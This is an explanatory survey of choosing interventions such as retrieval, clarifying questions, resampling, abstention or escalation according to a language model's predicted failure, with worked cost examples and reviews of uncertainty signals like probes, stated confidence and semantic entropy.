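# Choosing an intervention by the mistake a language model is predicted to make

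## What does it mean to choose an intervention by predicted failure?

A large language model answers written queries by generating text. It produces an answer even when it lacks the facts, and its wrong answers often look much like its right ones. Developers therefore add steps to catch or prevent mistakes. The system may fetch documents, ask the user for clarification, generate several answers and take a vote, or hand the case to a person. Each step adds expense or delay and fixes only some mistakes. The simplest design, a fixed policy, applies the same steps to every query. The alternative is to predict whether the model's answer will be wrong, and if possible how, and then choose a step that suits the prediction.

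A system of this kind has three parts. A predictor estimates the chance of failure from the query, a draft answer or the model's internal activity. A set of interventions contains the things the system can do instead of returning the model's first answer. A rule uses the prediction to choose an intervention, and the component that applies this rule to each query is called the router. For example, *Switchcraft* (2026), a router for models that operate software tools, estimates the probability that each candidate model will get the query right, and from those estimates the probability that they will all fail. If the probability that they will all fail is too high, the router calls no model and returns the query to the program that sent it, which can ask the user to clarify or try the most expensive model anyway. Otherwise, it picks the cheapest model whose estimated chance of success meets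 a set threshold. Choosing a different model could not have helped on 14.3% of the test queries, because every candidate failed on them.

Suppose a company's assistant answers staff questions about policy, starting with only the staff handbook. Someone asks whether the company will pay for a desk chair. The rule is in an expenses policy that the handbook leaves out, so the remedy is retrieval, which means fetching that policy and answering again. Someone else asks "how much leave do I get?" The answer differs for full-time and part-time staff, so the assistant should ask which applies. A third employee asks for the holiday pay due to a person who joined in mid-March. The handbook has every figure needed, but the assistant gets the multiplication wrong. Resampling, which means generating more answers and keeping the most common, will often fix this, because wrong totals tend to vary while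 the right one recurs. A question about next year's bonus scheme, which the board hasn't decided, calls for abstention, or declining to answer. A dispute over unpaid overtime that already involves lawyers calls for escalation to a person.

Each of these queries is an example of a failure mode, a kind of mistake with a common cause. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that matches failures to interventions in much the same way. It matches missing documents with retrieval, ambiguous queries with a clarifying question, a lack of ability with longer reasoning, and questions nobody could answer, such as what the weather will be in 2050, with an admission of ignorance.

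### The rule for choosing

The general rule is to add, for each available action, the action's own cost to the expected cost of the errors that remain after it, and to take the action with the lowest total:

total cost of an action = its own cost + (harm from a wrong answer × chance that the answer is still wrong)

Returning the first answer carries no added penalty. Abstaining avoids a wrong answer but leaves the employee without help, which is also a loss. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (Peale, Devic and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that compares the losses from three actions. Answering with a cheap model incurs that model's expected loss. Sending the query to a stronger source incurs that source's expected loss plus a fee, and abstaining incurs a fixed penalty. Passing a query on is therefore worthwhile only if the stronger source reduces the expected loss by at least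 the fee.

The table applies the rule to two of the assistant's queries, using invented numbers. In both cases, a wrong answer does 100 units of harm, and the model's first answer has a 40% chance of being wrong.

| Action | Own cost | Leave query: chance still wrong | Leave query: total | Chair query: chance still wrong | Chair query: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return the first answer | 0 | 40% | 40 | 40% | 40 |
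| Retrieve documents | 2 | 40% | 42 | 6% | **8** |
| Ask the user | 5 | 5% | **10** | 40% | 45 |
| Resample | 3 | 40% | 43 | 40% | 43 |
| Abstain | 20 | none | 20 | none | 20 |
| Escalate to a person | 30 | 2% | 32 | 2% | 32 |

Asking has the lowest expected loss for the leave query, and retrieving has the lowest for the chair query. A predictor that output only the 40% could not distinguish the two. If both kinds of query were equally common, a router using only that figure would have an average loss of 25 for retrieving and 27.5 for asking, and its best single action would be to decline both, at a loss of 20. The sizes of the losses matter as much as the probabilities. If a wrong answer to the leave query did only 10 units of harm, the expected loss would be 4 for returning the first answer and 5.5 for asking, so the router should return that answer.

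Working systems differ mainly in how they weigh an intervention's expected benefit against the resources it uses. *RASER* (2026), a router for questions whose answers have to be pieced together from several documents, uses an explicit exchange rate between answer quality and tokens (the fragments of text that users of a model pay for). It predicts the quality of the answer that each of three retrieval procedures would give, subtracts the procedure's token use multiplied by the exchange rate, and chooses the procedure with the highest result. At a rate of zero, it always chooses the procedure with the best predicted answer. As the rate rises, a procedure that uses more tokens needs a larger advantage in predicted quality to be chosen, and at a high enough rate the router always chooses single retrieval, which uses the fewest tokens.

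### Where the idea comes from

In its oldest form, the rule allows one alternative to answering, which is to abstain. Peale and colleagues trace this option back at least to Chow in 1957, and the usual treatment gives abstaining a fixed penalty. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, survey the work that followed and describe the standard design as a predictor joined to a "rejector". They give two reasons to reject a case, which already amount to a rough sorting by failure mode: the model cannot settle the case from the information available, or the case is too unlike the training data. *SelectiveNet* (2019) credits El-Yaniv and Wiener, in 2010, with the modern form, in which a selection function decides which of the model's predictions to release.

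Other researchers added alternatives to withholding a prediction. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, an email assistant that estimated the probability that a message's reader wanted to schedule a meeting. Below one threshold it did nothing, above a higher one it opened the calendar and drafted the appointment, and in between it asked the user. The thresholds came from comparing expected utilities, so the threshold for acting rose when the user was deep in another task and an unwanted pop-up would do more harm. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) made the penalty for deferring a case depend on who receives it. For example, if a model is poor at spotting melanomas without pigment but the doctor who would take over is even worse, the model should make the prediction despite its low confidence. They prove that their method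 reduces to the older reject option when the recipient's expected loss is the same for every case.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) applied this idea to language models in *FrugalGPT*. They built a cascade, which passes a query to the next model in a sequence when confidence in the current answer is low. In one task, identifying gold-price trends from news headlines, a small scoring model rated each answer from 0 to 1. The cascade kept the answer from GPT-J, a cheap model, if it scored above 0.96. Otherwise it tried the mid-priced J1-L and kept that answer if it scored above 0.37. If neither answer passed, it called GPT-4, the strongest model available at the time. This cascade cost 80% less than sending every query to GPT-4 and was 1.5% more accurate, partly because the cheaper models were sometimes right where GPT-4 was wrong.

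### Measuring the predictor and the system

Two quantities describe a system that is free to stay silent. Coverage is the share of queries it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose the policy assistant receives 100 questions and would get 15 wrong if it answered them all. It declines 20 and gets 4 of the remaining 80 wrong. Its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 4 in 80, or 5%. The 20 questions it declined contained 11 errors, and also 9 answers that would have been right. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to fix the selective risk in advance. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, they held a classifier's error to 2%, with 99.9% certainty, while it still answered almost 60% of cases. (An error there meant that the right label was missing from the classifier's five best guesses.)

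The predictor needs its own measures, such as calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. If the assistant gives 50 answers at 90% confidence, about 45 should be correct; if only 35 are, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The usual summary measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by similar confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to groups with more answers. A well-calibrated model may still be unable to tell which of its answers are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time has perfect calibration.

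AUROC measures how well a predictor separates wrong answers from right ones. It is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if two wrong answers have risk scores of 0.8 and 0.4 and three right answers have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. As *PredictaBoard* (2025) notes, any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the AUROC unchanged, so a predictor with badly wrong probabilities can still have a high AUROC.

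A router that compares expected losses can fail if its predictor is poorly calibrated or cannot separate wrong answers from right ones. Suppose that 30 of 100 answers would be wrong, and that each wrong answer carries a loss of 100 and each abstention a loss of 20. The router should then abstain whenever the risk of error exceeds 20%. One predictor assigns a risk of 10% to every answer that would be wrong and 2% to every other. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but every score is below 20%, so the router releases all 100 answers, for a total loss of 3,000. Another predictor assigns 30% to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5, and the router abstains on every question, for a total loss of 2,000. Abstaining on only the 30 wrong answers would have given a total loss of 600.

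The first predictor's fault is easier to repair than the second's. Using questions with known answers, the developer can see that the first predictor's cut-off belongs somewhere between 2% and 10%, which reduces the cost to 600. No cut-off makes the constant predictor useful. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method likewise finds the cut-off from labelled data, so it needs only a confidence score that ranks answers sensibly. The cut-offs of 0.96 and 0.37 in the headline cascade were also fitted, and they need not correspond to any real probability of being right. But a fitted cut-off holds only for the prices and actions it was fitted to. When the fee for a stronger model changes, or when the router must choose among six actions, it needs scores that can be used as probabilities. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), on confidence estimates for models that answer questions about images, accordingly chooses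 among trained estimators by a weighted sum of AUROC and calibration, with slightly more weight on AUROC. Developers will usually have to measure calibration themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public technical reports and model cards of nine releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Three claims that can come apart

The case for choosing interventions by predicted failure depends on three claims, each of which needs separate evidence: that the system can detect when an answer is wrong, that it can identify why, and that acting on this information improves the results.

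Reported methods for detecting a model's wrong answers do much better than chance but are far from perfect. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, find that AUROC in published work on factual questions mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated predictor with an AUROC of 0.71 on a model that errs 25% of the time. To reduce the error rate to 5% by abstaining, the system had to discard 52% of its correct answers.

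Predicting that a model will fail and identifying the cause are separate skills. Liu and colleagues gave six models queries that each had one of three known problems (a missing document, an ambiguity, or a demand beyond the model's ability) and had them choose between retrieving documents, asking the user a question and reasoning for longer. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, chose correctly in 55% of cases. The weaker models attributed most of their difficulties to ambiguous queries and hardly any to their own limits. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the 55% figure is weak evidence about current systems, but it is worth testing any router for the same pattern of errors.

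Even when a model's failure is correctly predicted, there may be no useful way to intervene. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) treat abstaining, asking, deferring and stopping as interventions, each worth making only when its expected benefit outweighs its drawbacks. They observe that two runs of an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps) can have the same risk of failure even though a quick question would rescue one and nothing would now help the other. A rule of intervening whenever risk passes a threshold would treat both runs the same. That rule is right only where the benefit of intervening rises with the risk.

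The router's gain also depends on the policy it is compared with. In the policy example, a router that always identified the cause would have a loss of 10 on the leave query and 8 on the chair query, an average of 9. A fixed policy that always retrieved documents and asked the user would have losses of 12 and 13, provided that the two steps do not interfere with each other. The router's advantage is small, and a wrong diagnosis raises the loss sharply, to 42 if it retrieves documents for the leave query and 45 if it asks the user about the chair. With these numbers, the router must identify the right cause about 90% of the time to beat the fixed policy. Below about 68%, it does worse than declining both queries.

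## Can a system tell that an answer will be wrong?

A router can act only on something the system can measure. Researchers have tested five kinds of signal: the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, the confidence it states when asked, the agreement among several of its answers, its internal activity, and a separate model's prediction of whether the answer is correct. The signals differ in how much computation they need, how much access to the model they require, and how early they become available.

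| Signal | Extra work per query | Access needed | When it is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Almost none | Probabilities of the generated tokens | As the model writes |
| Stated confidence | Usually a few tokens | Text only | Before or after the answer |
| Agreement among samples | Several more full answers, and a comparison of their meanings | Text only | After the last sample |
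| Probe | One small calculation | Internal activations, and marked answers for training | Before, during or after the answer |
| Separate model | One call to another model, often a small one | Text, and usually marked answers for training | Before the answer if it uses only the question, otherwise after |

### How each signal works

A language model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The system multiplies the probabilities of the chosen tokens to get the probability of the whole answer. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. Longer answers score lower simply because they have more tokens, so developers often use the average per token or the lowest single probability instead. The calculation takes very little compute, but some commercial services do not release token probabilities. The score also mixes uncertainty about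 the fact with uncertainty about the wording. If a model gives "one month" and "a calendar month" a probability of 0.45 each, either answer looks doubtful, although they mean the same thing.

*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) measures how widely the model spreads its probability at each step, then scores the answer by combining the average spread with the largest. Across eight question-answering tests and ten models, this score performed about as well as methods that need several samples.

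Stated confidence is easier to get, because the system can ask any model that returns text how likely its answer is to be right. But the reply depends heavily on the form of the request. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models in three ways: for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and for a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. The rank correlations between the three ranged from −0.07 to 0.25, where 1 would mean the same ordering. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet in more than a quarter of those cases the same model chose to pass. Under that scoring, answering gains points on average whenever the chance of being right exceeds two-thirds, so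 the number and the choice contradicted each other in those cases.

Agreement relies on what the model does when asked repeatedly. The best-known measure is semantic entropy, which takes four steps. The system samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same, works out each group's share of the samples, and calculates the entropy of the shares:

H = −Σ p ln p

Suppose the policy assistant answers a question about notice periods ten times. Seven answers mean one month, two mean three months and one means two weeks. The three groups contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so the semantic entropy is about 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It could range from 0, if all ten answers agreed, to about 2.30, if all ten differed. A simpler measure is the share of the largest group, here 70%, but it ignores how the other answers are divided. That share is the same for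 a split of 7 and 3 as for a split of 7, 1, 1 and 1, although their entropies are 0.61 and 0.94. Some versions of semantic entropy weight each answer by its probability instead of counting answers.

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues published a fuller study in *Nature* in 2024. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the 2024 study showed the measure detects confabulations, one class of false answers, and works on new kinds of question. Confabulations are arbitrary inventions that tend to change from one sample to the next, so disagreement between samples should expose them. The drawback is that ten samples require generating about ten times as much text as one answer, and a further model usually has to compare their meanings.

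A probe is a small classifier that can predict whether a model will answer correctly without generating repeated answers. It uses the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) built a very simple probe. They recorded the activations at the last token of each trivia question, let the model answer, and marked the answers. They then took the difference between the average activations for questions the model got right and the average for those it got wrong. This difference is a direction, and a new question's score is how far its activations lie along it. About 160 marked answers were enough for a robust probe, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of 48,540. Scoring a question takes almost no computing, but the developer needs access to the activations, which a service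 that returns only text does not provide.

How well a probe detects wrong answers depends on which token it reads. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) compared probes at different token positions, using a model's answers to TriviaQA questions. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, the probe's AUROC was 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.71 at the last token of the answer, and 0.85 at the tokens that carry the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The best score based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.75.

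Some of a probe's success may come from clues in the question that can be found without access to the model. Ghosh and colleagues compared probes with a classifier that used only the words of the question. Both predicted whether ten samples would disagree, not whether the answer would be wrong. On factual questions, the probe at the first layer where it became useful failed to beat the word-based classifier in 9 of 11 tests. At its best layer, the probe averaged 0.88, against 0.81 for the words. A probe's advantage can therefore look larger when it is compared with a weaker predictor. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.88, against 0.66 for prompt length. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap for one small coding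 model when they used the words of the programming problem as the comparison, with 0.91 for the probe and 0.86 for the words.

The fifth signal comes from a separate model, such as an assessor, which predicts from the question alone whether the answer will be correct. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues converted each question into 3,072 numbers with a commercial text-embedding model and trained a classifier on them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the assessor scored 0.85 on the trivia it was trained on, compared with 0.80 for the probe. On questions about which country a city is in, the assessor fell to 0.66 and the probe to 0.73. The assessor had apparently learned which trivia topics were hard, which did not help it with the city questions.

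The other type is a judge, which checks a finished answer, as the scoring model in *FrugalGPT* does. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compares five models that return a fixed verdict with a probability against GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model. Each judge's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad answers it catches and the share of good ones it passes. On answers that contradicted or went beyond their source documents, the best verdict model and GPT-6 Sol both scored about 83%. The verdict model cost 9 cents for 2,675 answers, and GPT-6 Sol cost $10.97. On answers that broke the user's instructions, the verdict model scored 71% and GPT-6 Sol scored 79%.

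The verdict model and GPT-6 Sol scored equally on source documents but tended to make opposite mistakes. The verdict model missed 31.5% of the bad answers and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the good ones, while GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. The verdict model would suit a system that sends every flagged answer to an expensive expert, and GPT-6 Sol would suit one in which a missed error does serious harm.

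### How well the signals perform

The table below gives AUROC from studies that tested two or more signals on the same questions. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) studied reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) looked for invented names, dates and citations in answers several paragraphs long. The first two rows come from *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), and the probe figure given for them is the better of two.

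| Model and test | Token probabilities | Stated confidence | Agreement | Probe | Assessor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, trivia | 0.66 | – | 0.88 | 0.81 | – | *Entropy Alone* |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical questions | 0.69 | – | 0.69 | 0.64 | – | *Entropy Alone* |
| Llama 3.3 70B, countries of cities, before answering | – | 0.69 | – | 0.88 | 0.67 | Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues |
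| Llama 3.3 70B, school maths problems, before answering | – | 0.60 | – | 0.50 | 0.57 | Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues |
| Qwen3-14B (reasoning), facts about named entities | – | 0.81 | – | 0.91 | – | Xi and colleagues |
| Ministral-3-8B (reasoning), SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions | – | 0.53 | – | 0.63 | – | Xi and colleagues |
| Three reasoning models, maths, two samples | – | 0.73 | 0.71 | – | – | Del and colleagues |
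| Three reasoning models, humanities, two samples | – | 0.70 | 0.63 | – | – | Del and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 70B, long answers | – | – | 0.71 | 0.87 | – | Obeso and colleagues |

How well a signal predicts wrong answers depends about as much on the subject of the questions as on the signal itself. Semantic entropy scored 0.88 for a small Llama model on trivia but 0.69 for the same model on medicine, where it was no better than token probabilities. A developer who picks a signal from published averages could easily pick the wrong one, so it is better to test several on the system's own questions.

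The probe's score of 0.50 on school maths is a failure to transfer, since Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had trained it only on trivia. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on maths and reached 0.84 and 0.79 with two models specialised in the subject. Orgad and colleagues likewise found that a probe carried over only between tasks that call for similar skills. A change of subject can also spoil a probe's probabilities while leaving its ranking useful. Xi and colleagues saw this when they moved a probe from trivia to maths, and it would mislead a router that compares expected losses. (Questions also change after a system goes into use, which raises the same difficulty.)

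On factual questions, Xi and colleagues' probe beat stated confidence on every measure they used, for both models and all four question sets. The widest gap was in calibration. Qwen3-14B answered 6.6% of SimpleQA questions correctly, but its stated confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 66 percentage points on average. The probe's calibration error was 0.075. Many developers cannot use a probe on a live system, so the researchers also retrained the model to state confidence that matched the probe's estimate. On unfamiliar questions, this cut the calibration error of stated confidence from 0.54 to 0.11.

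But their probe mostly separated questions the model could answer from those it could not. When they compared right and wrong answers to the same question, AUROC fell to about 0.65 for Qwen3-14B and 0.64 for Ministral. Choosing the sample with the highest probe score was little better than taking a majority vote. A router can therefore use a probe like this to identify risky questions, even if the probe is not much help in finding a better answer among the samples.

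Studies disagree on whether stated confidence or agreement among samples better predicts a wrong answer. On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues found that agreement among ten samples separated right answers from wrong ones about twice as sharply as stated confidence did. Stated confidence had the lower calibration error, but only because it stayed close to the models' overall success rate of 28%. In larger reasoning models, Del and colleagues found that stated confidence did better than agreement at two samples and slightly better at eight. The number of samples explains part of this difference, because two samples can only agree or disagree. The models' reasoning may explain more of it, because a reasoning model often tries and discards several solutions before it answers, so a single response can already reflect doubt that would otherwise appear only across samples.

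Combining the agreement score with stated confidence worked better than drawing more samples for either signal alone. Del and colleagues drew two samples and averaged the two signals. In maths this gave an AUROC of 0.84, against 0.81 for stated confidence alone and 0.79 for agreement alone, each with eight samples. The combination reached 0.80 in science and engineering, 0.75 in the humanities and 0.65 in law, where it was weakest.

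A long answer can contain dozens of claims, some true and some invented, so Obeso and colleagues trained probes to score every token, which lets a system flag a false name as it appears. Their probe reached 0.87, and 0.90 when they also adjusted the model slightly during training. Probes trained on short answers did not work well on long ones, but probes trained on long answers worked on short ones. The labels behind these figures came from a language model with web search and are imperfect. In a check with planted errors, the labeling model caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

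Agreement detects errors less well in long answers, partly because errors build on each other. Once a response has named a fictitious court case, the judge and date that follow have to fit it, and the model may show little uncertainty about them. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured this in four Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on fabrications that directly followed another than on the first in a run, and there were almost four times as many of these later fabrications as first ones. An entropy threshold that catches the first fabrication may therefore miss many of the later ones. This matters less if the system stops writing or checks the whole passage at the first flag.

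### Errors made with confidence

None of these signals reliably detects an error that the model makes every time. Suppose the policy assistant answers every question about leave as if the person asking works full time. It will give the same figure in all ten samples, so the semantic entropy will be 0, and part-time staff will get a wrong answer that the score can't distinguish from a correct one.

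Such errors can be common on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed results from 53 participants in a graduate computing course, who drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. At least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers matched in 77% of the results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of results and was wrong in 36% of those, and its overall accuracy was slightly higher. The participants wrote their own prompts, but a smaller repeat with one fixed prompt also found that the larger model's answers agreed more and were no more accurate. GPT-4.1 is an old model and answered here without long reasoning, so the 48% is not an estimate for current systems. Reasoning does seem to help, as the mini model's error rate at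 high agreement fell from 39% to 28% when participants asked it to reason step by step.

Checking an answer with a different model does not catch every error, because two models that learned from similar text can share a misconception. In an exploratory test, Ding found that GPT and Claude models picked the same wrong options more often than chance would explain, at least among the smaller models.

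A model can also be confidently wrong about something it usually gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases. They first kept questions that a model answered correctly in its most likely response and in five random samples, which they took as evidence that it had the fact. They then put each question in a new setting and kept those the model now got wrong. In one setting, the user sounded like a child with a school project. The other described two students preparing for a test. Finally, they kept the errors on which the model's certainty passed a threshold. They measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that misclassified the fewest answers in a set with equal numbers of right and wrong ones.

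Of the errors on facts the model had just shown it could produce, between 10% and 40% passed the threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. The study left out cases where the model had the wrong fact throughout, so it does not give the total number of confident errors. It tested open models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and the largest was at least as prone to confident errors as its smaller relative. Confident errors also recurred across settings more often than chance would predict. With Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, 27% of those found in either setting appeared in both, compared with under 4% for random selections of errors.

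Simhi and colleagues then checked how many errors three common detectors would miss. The detectors used the probability of the first token, the variety of sampled answers, and predictive entropy, which averages the unpredictability of the model's outputs. All three missed a substantial share, and the detector based on variety did worst. A stricter threshold would catch more errors, but it would also reject more correct answers, because the model gave many of those with low certainty.

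They did not test probes, which might do better because they are trained on answers marked right or wrong and do not rely on the model being unsure when it is wrong. An example from Xi and colleagues suggests a partial gain. When asked which British city was the first European City of Culture, Qwen3-14B answered York with a stated confidence of 85%, but the correct answer is Glasgow. The probe gave York a 66% chance of being correct, which is closer to the truth but would still pass many thresholds. A judge that can consult documents has an independent source of evidence, but it has to fetch and read them.

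A model can also be uncertain when its answer is right. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, give the example of asking what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word. "Anagram" and "dyslexia" are both reasonable answers, so a model that alternates between them looks unreliable without being wrong. They found that, across six measures of uncertainty, high scores predicted errors less well on ambiguous questions than on clear ones.

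### Signals before and after the answer

Only a probe, an assessor or a request for stated confidence can give a forecast before the model starts to answer. Such a forecast can't distinguish the samples that will be right from those that will be wrong. The activations at the end of a question are the same whatever the model goes on to write, so if the model would answer correctly in six samples out of ten, a probe at that point gives all ten the same score.

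Long reasoning makes early forecasts harder still. Lugoloobi and colleagues probed GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, before it began to answer maths problems. When they raised its reasoning setting from low to high, its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but a simple probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe scored 0.76 at the high setting, so some of the information may still have been there in a less accessible form. But on another set of maths problems, the flexible probe predicted the model's success rate much worse than the simple one did. Xi and colleagues placed their probe after the reasoning and just before the final answer, where it can capture the result of the reasoning, but by then the system has already done most of that computation.

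The timing of a prediction limits what the router can usefully do. If the prediction needs only the question, the router can choose a stronger model, fetch documents or ask the user before the model generates an answer. If a probe runs as the model writes, the router can stop a long response partway through, as Obeso and colleagues did in a demonstration. A signal that needs the finished answer leaves most remedies open but saves none of the computation used for the draft. By then, the user has already read the mistake if the program displays text as the model writes it, and a model that can take actions may already have done something such as send an email. Semantic entropy is available last, when the system already has the samples it needs for a majority vote, so deciding to resample adds little.

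## Can it tell which kind of mistake is coming, and does the kind matter?

A router that chooses between fetching a document, asking the user and rewording the question needs a prediction of which kind of mistake is likely, as well as how likely a mistake is. In experiments on small models, some remedies that take little compute fixed one kind of mistake many times more often than another. Predicting the kind of mistake has proved harder than predicting whether an answer will be wrong.

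### Do different mistakes need different remedies?

A model can get a factual question wrong because it lacks the fact, or because it has the fact but fails to produce it. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separated these cases in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked a model each question six times, after three sample questions with answers. They took the model to lack the fact if it was wrong every time, and to have the fact if it was right every time. They then repeated the questions it had got right every time, using prompts that might bring out a mistake. The mildest prompt asked for accurate answers, and the harshest began with three questions followed by false answers. The models got 4–24% of these repeated questions wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the prompt. For example, Llama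 3.1 8B first gave Greenland's national animal as the polar bear, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for the truth.

The researchers then tried to correct both kinds of error by adding a sentence that asked for factual and precise answers despite any problems in the text. The added sentence corrected 9–51% of the errors on facts the models had, but only 1–3% of the errors on facts they lacked.

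Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers chose their cases. For every question in the first group, they already had a prompt that produced the right answer, so any change of wording could bring that answer back. Other versions of the added sentence worked about as well, which fits that explanation. The experiment also tried only one remedy, and a developer would need to know whether retrieval works better than rewording when the fact is missing and worse when it is there.

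Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, used the same test of knowledge with more natural prompts, and tried a different remedy called steering, which alters a model's activations while it answers. They averaged the activations recorded for right answers and for wrong ones, then added the difference to the activations for each new question:

new activations = old activations + α × (average for right answers − average for wrong answers)

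The number α sets the strength of the change. Steering adds no facts, so it should help only when the model already has the fact it needs. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13–21% of errors when the models had the fact and 5–7% when they lacked it. This supports distinguishing the two kinds of error, but steering left most errors uncorrected even when the models had the fact.

*HACK* also sorts errors by the model's certainty, which gives four kinds:

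| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the fact | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Model lacks the fact | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

How certain the model is affects whether a router will detect an error, and what the model knows affects which fix might work. Hesitation should be the easiest kind of error to handle, because the model's samples will tend to disagree and the model can produce the right answer. An uninformed guess should be the hardest, because the model's output gives little warning and only outside information can correct it.

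Confident errors made up 9–43% of the errors on facts the models had learned, about the same share as in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. This time, the researchers also tested whether probes could catch them. Methods based on certainty did well on errors in general but much worse on confident ones. Prompting the model to check its own answer did worst. Ordinary probes lost little accuracy on confident errors, and a probe trained on extra examples of them caught the most, beating the other methods by 1–5%.

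### Errors that rewording corrects

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, defined failure modes by how an error responds to rewording. They took factual questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B answered wrongly and asked each one again in up to 30 paraphrases, under several instructions and five sampling settings. An error was recoverable if any of these attempts gave the right answer. It was persistent if every attempt gave a wrong answer with no sign of doubt. If no attempt was right but the model said at least once that it was unsure, the question went into a third group, expressed uncertainty. (Kim and colleagues call persistent errors "confabulations", although work on semantic entropy uses that word for inventions that vary from sample to sample.)

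With ten paraphrases and instructions that asked only for an answer, 62% of the errors were recoverable, 36% were persistent and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When the researchers added an instruction that allowed the models to say "I don't know", the persistent share fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. So the models could express uncertainty about most of the facts they never got right. They might not have done so in reply to the user's own wording, because one "I don't know" among many attempts was enough to classify a question as expressed uncertainty.

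Kim and colleagues then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors. The methods received only the original question, not the paraphrases or the labels. The seven that relied on uncertainty estimates corrected about 30% of the recoverable errors they detected but only 2–4% of the persistent ones. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the persistent errors, far more than any other group, but they corrected an even larger share of the recoverable errors.

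This last result weakens the case for diagnosis. If outside knowledge repairs more errors of both kinds, knowing the kind of error only helps decide whether a cheaper remedy would be good enough. Suppose that a wrong answer does 100 units of harm, and that rewording costs 1 unit and repairs 30% of recoverable errors and 3% of persistent ones, while retrieval repairs 40% and 20%. Retrieval is the better choice for recoverable errors if it costs less than 11 units, and for persistent errors if it costs less than 18. Telling the two kinds apart changes the decision only when retrieval costs between 11 and 18 units.

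Developers may be using retrieval where they don't need it. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers on hallucination. In 15% of them, the researchers concluded that a model needed outside knowledge or retraining, but in most of those papers they hadn't checked whether rewording the question removed the errors.

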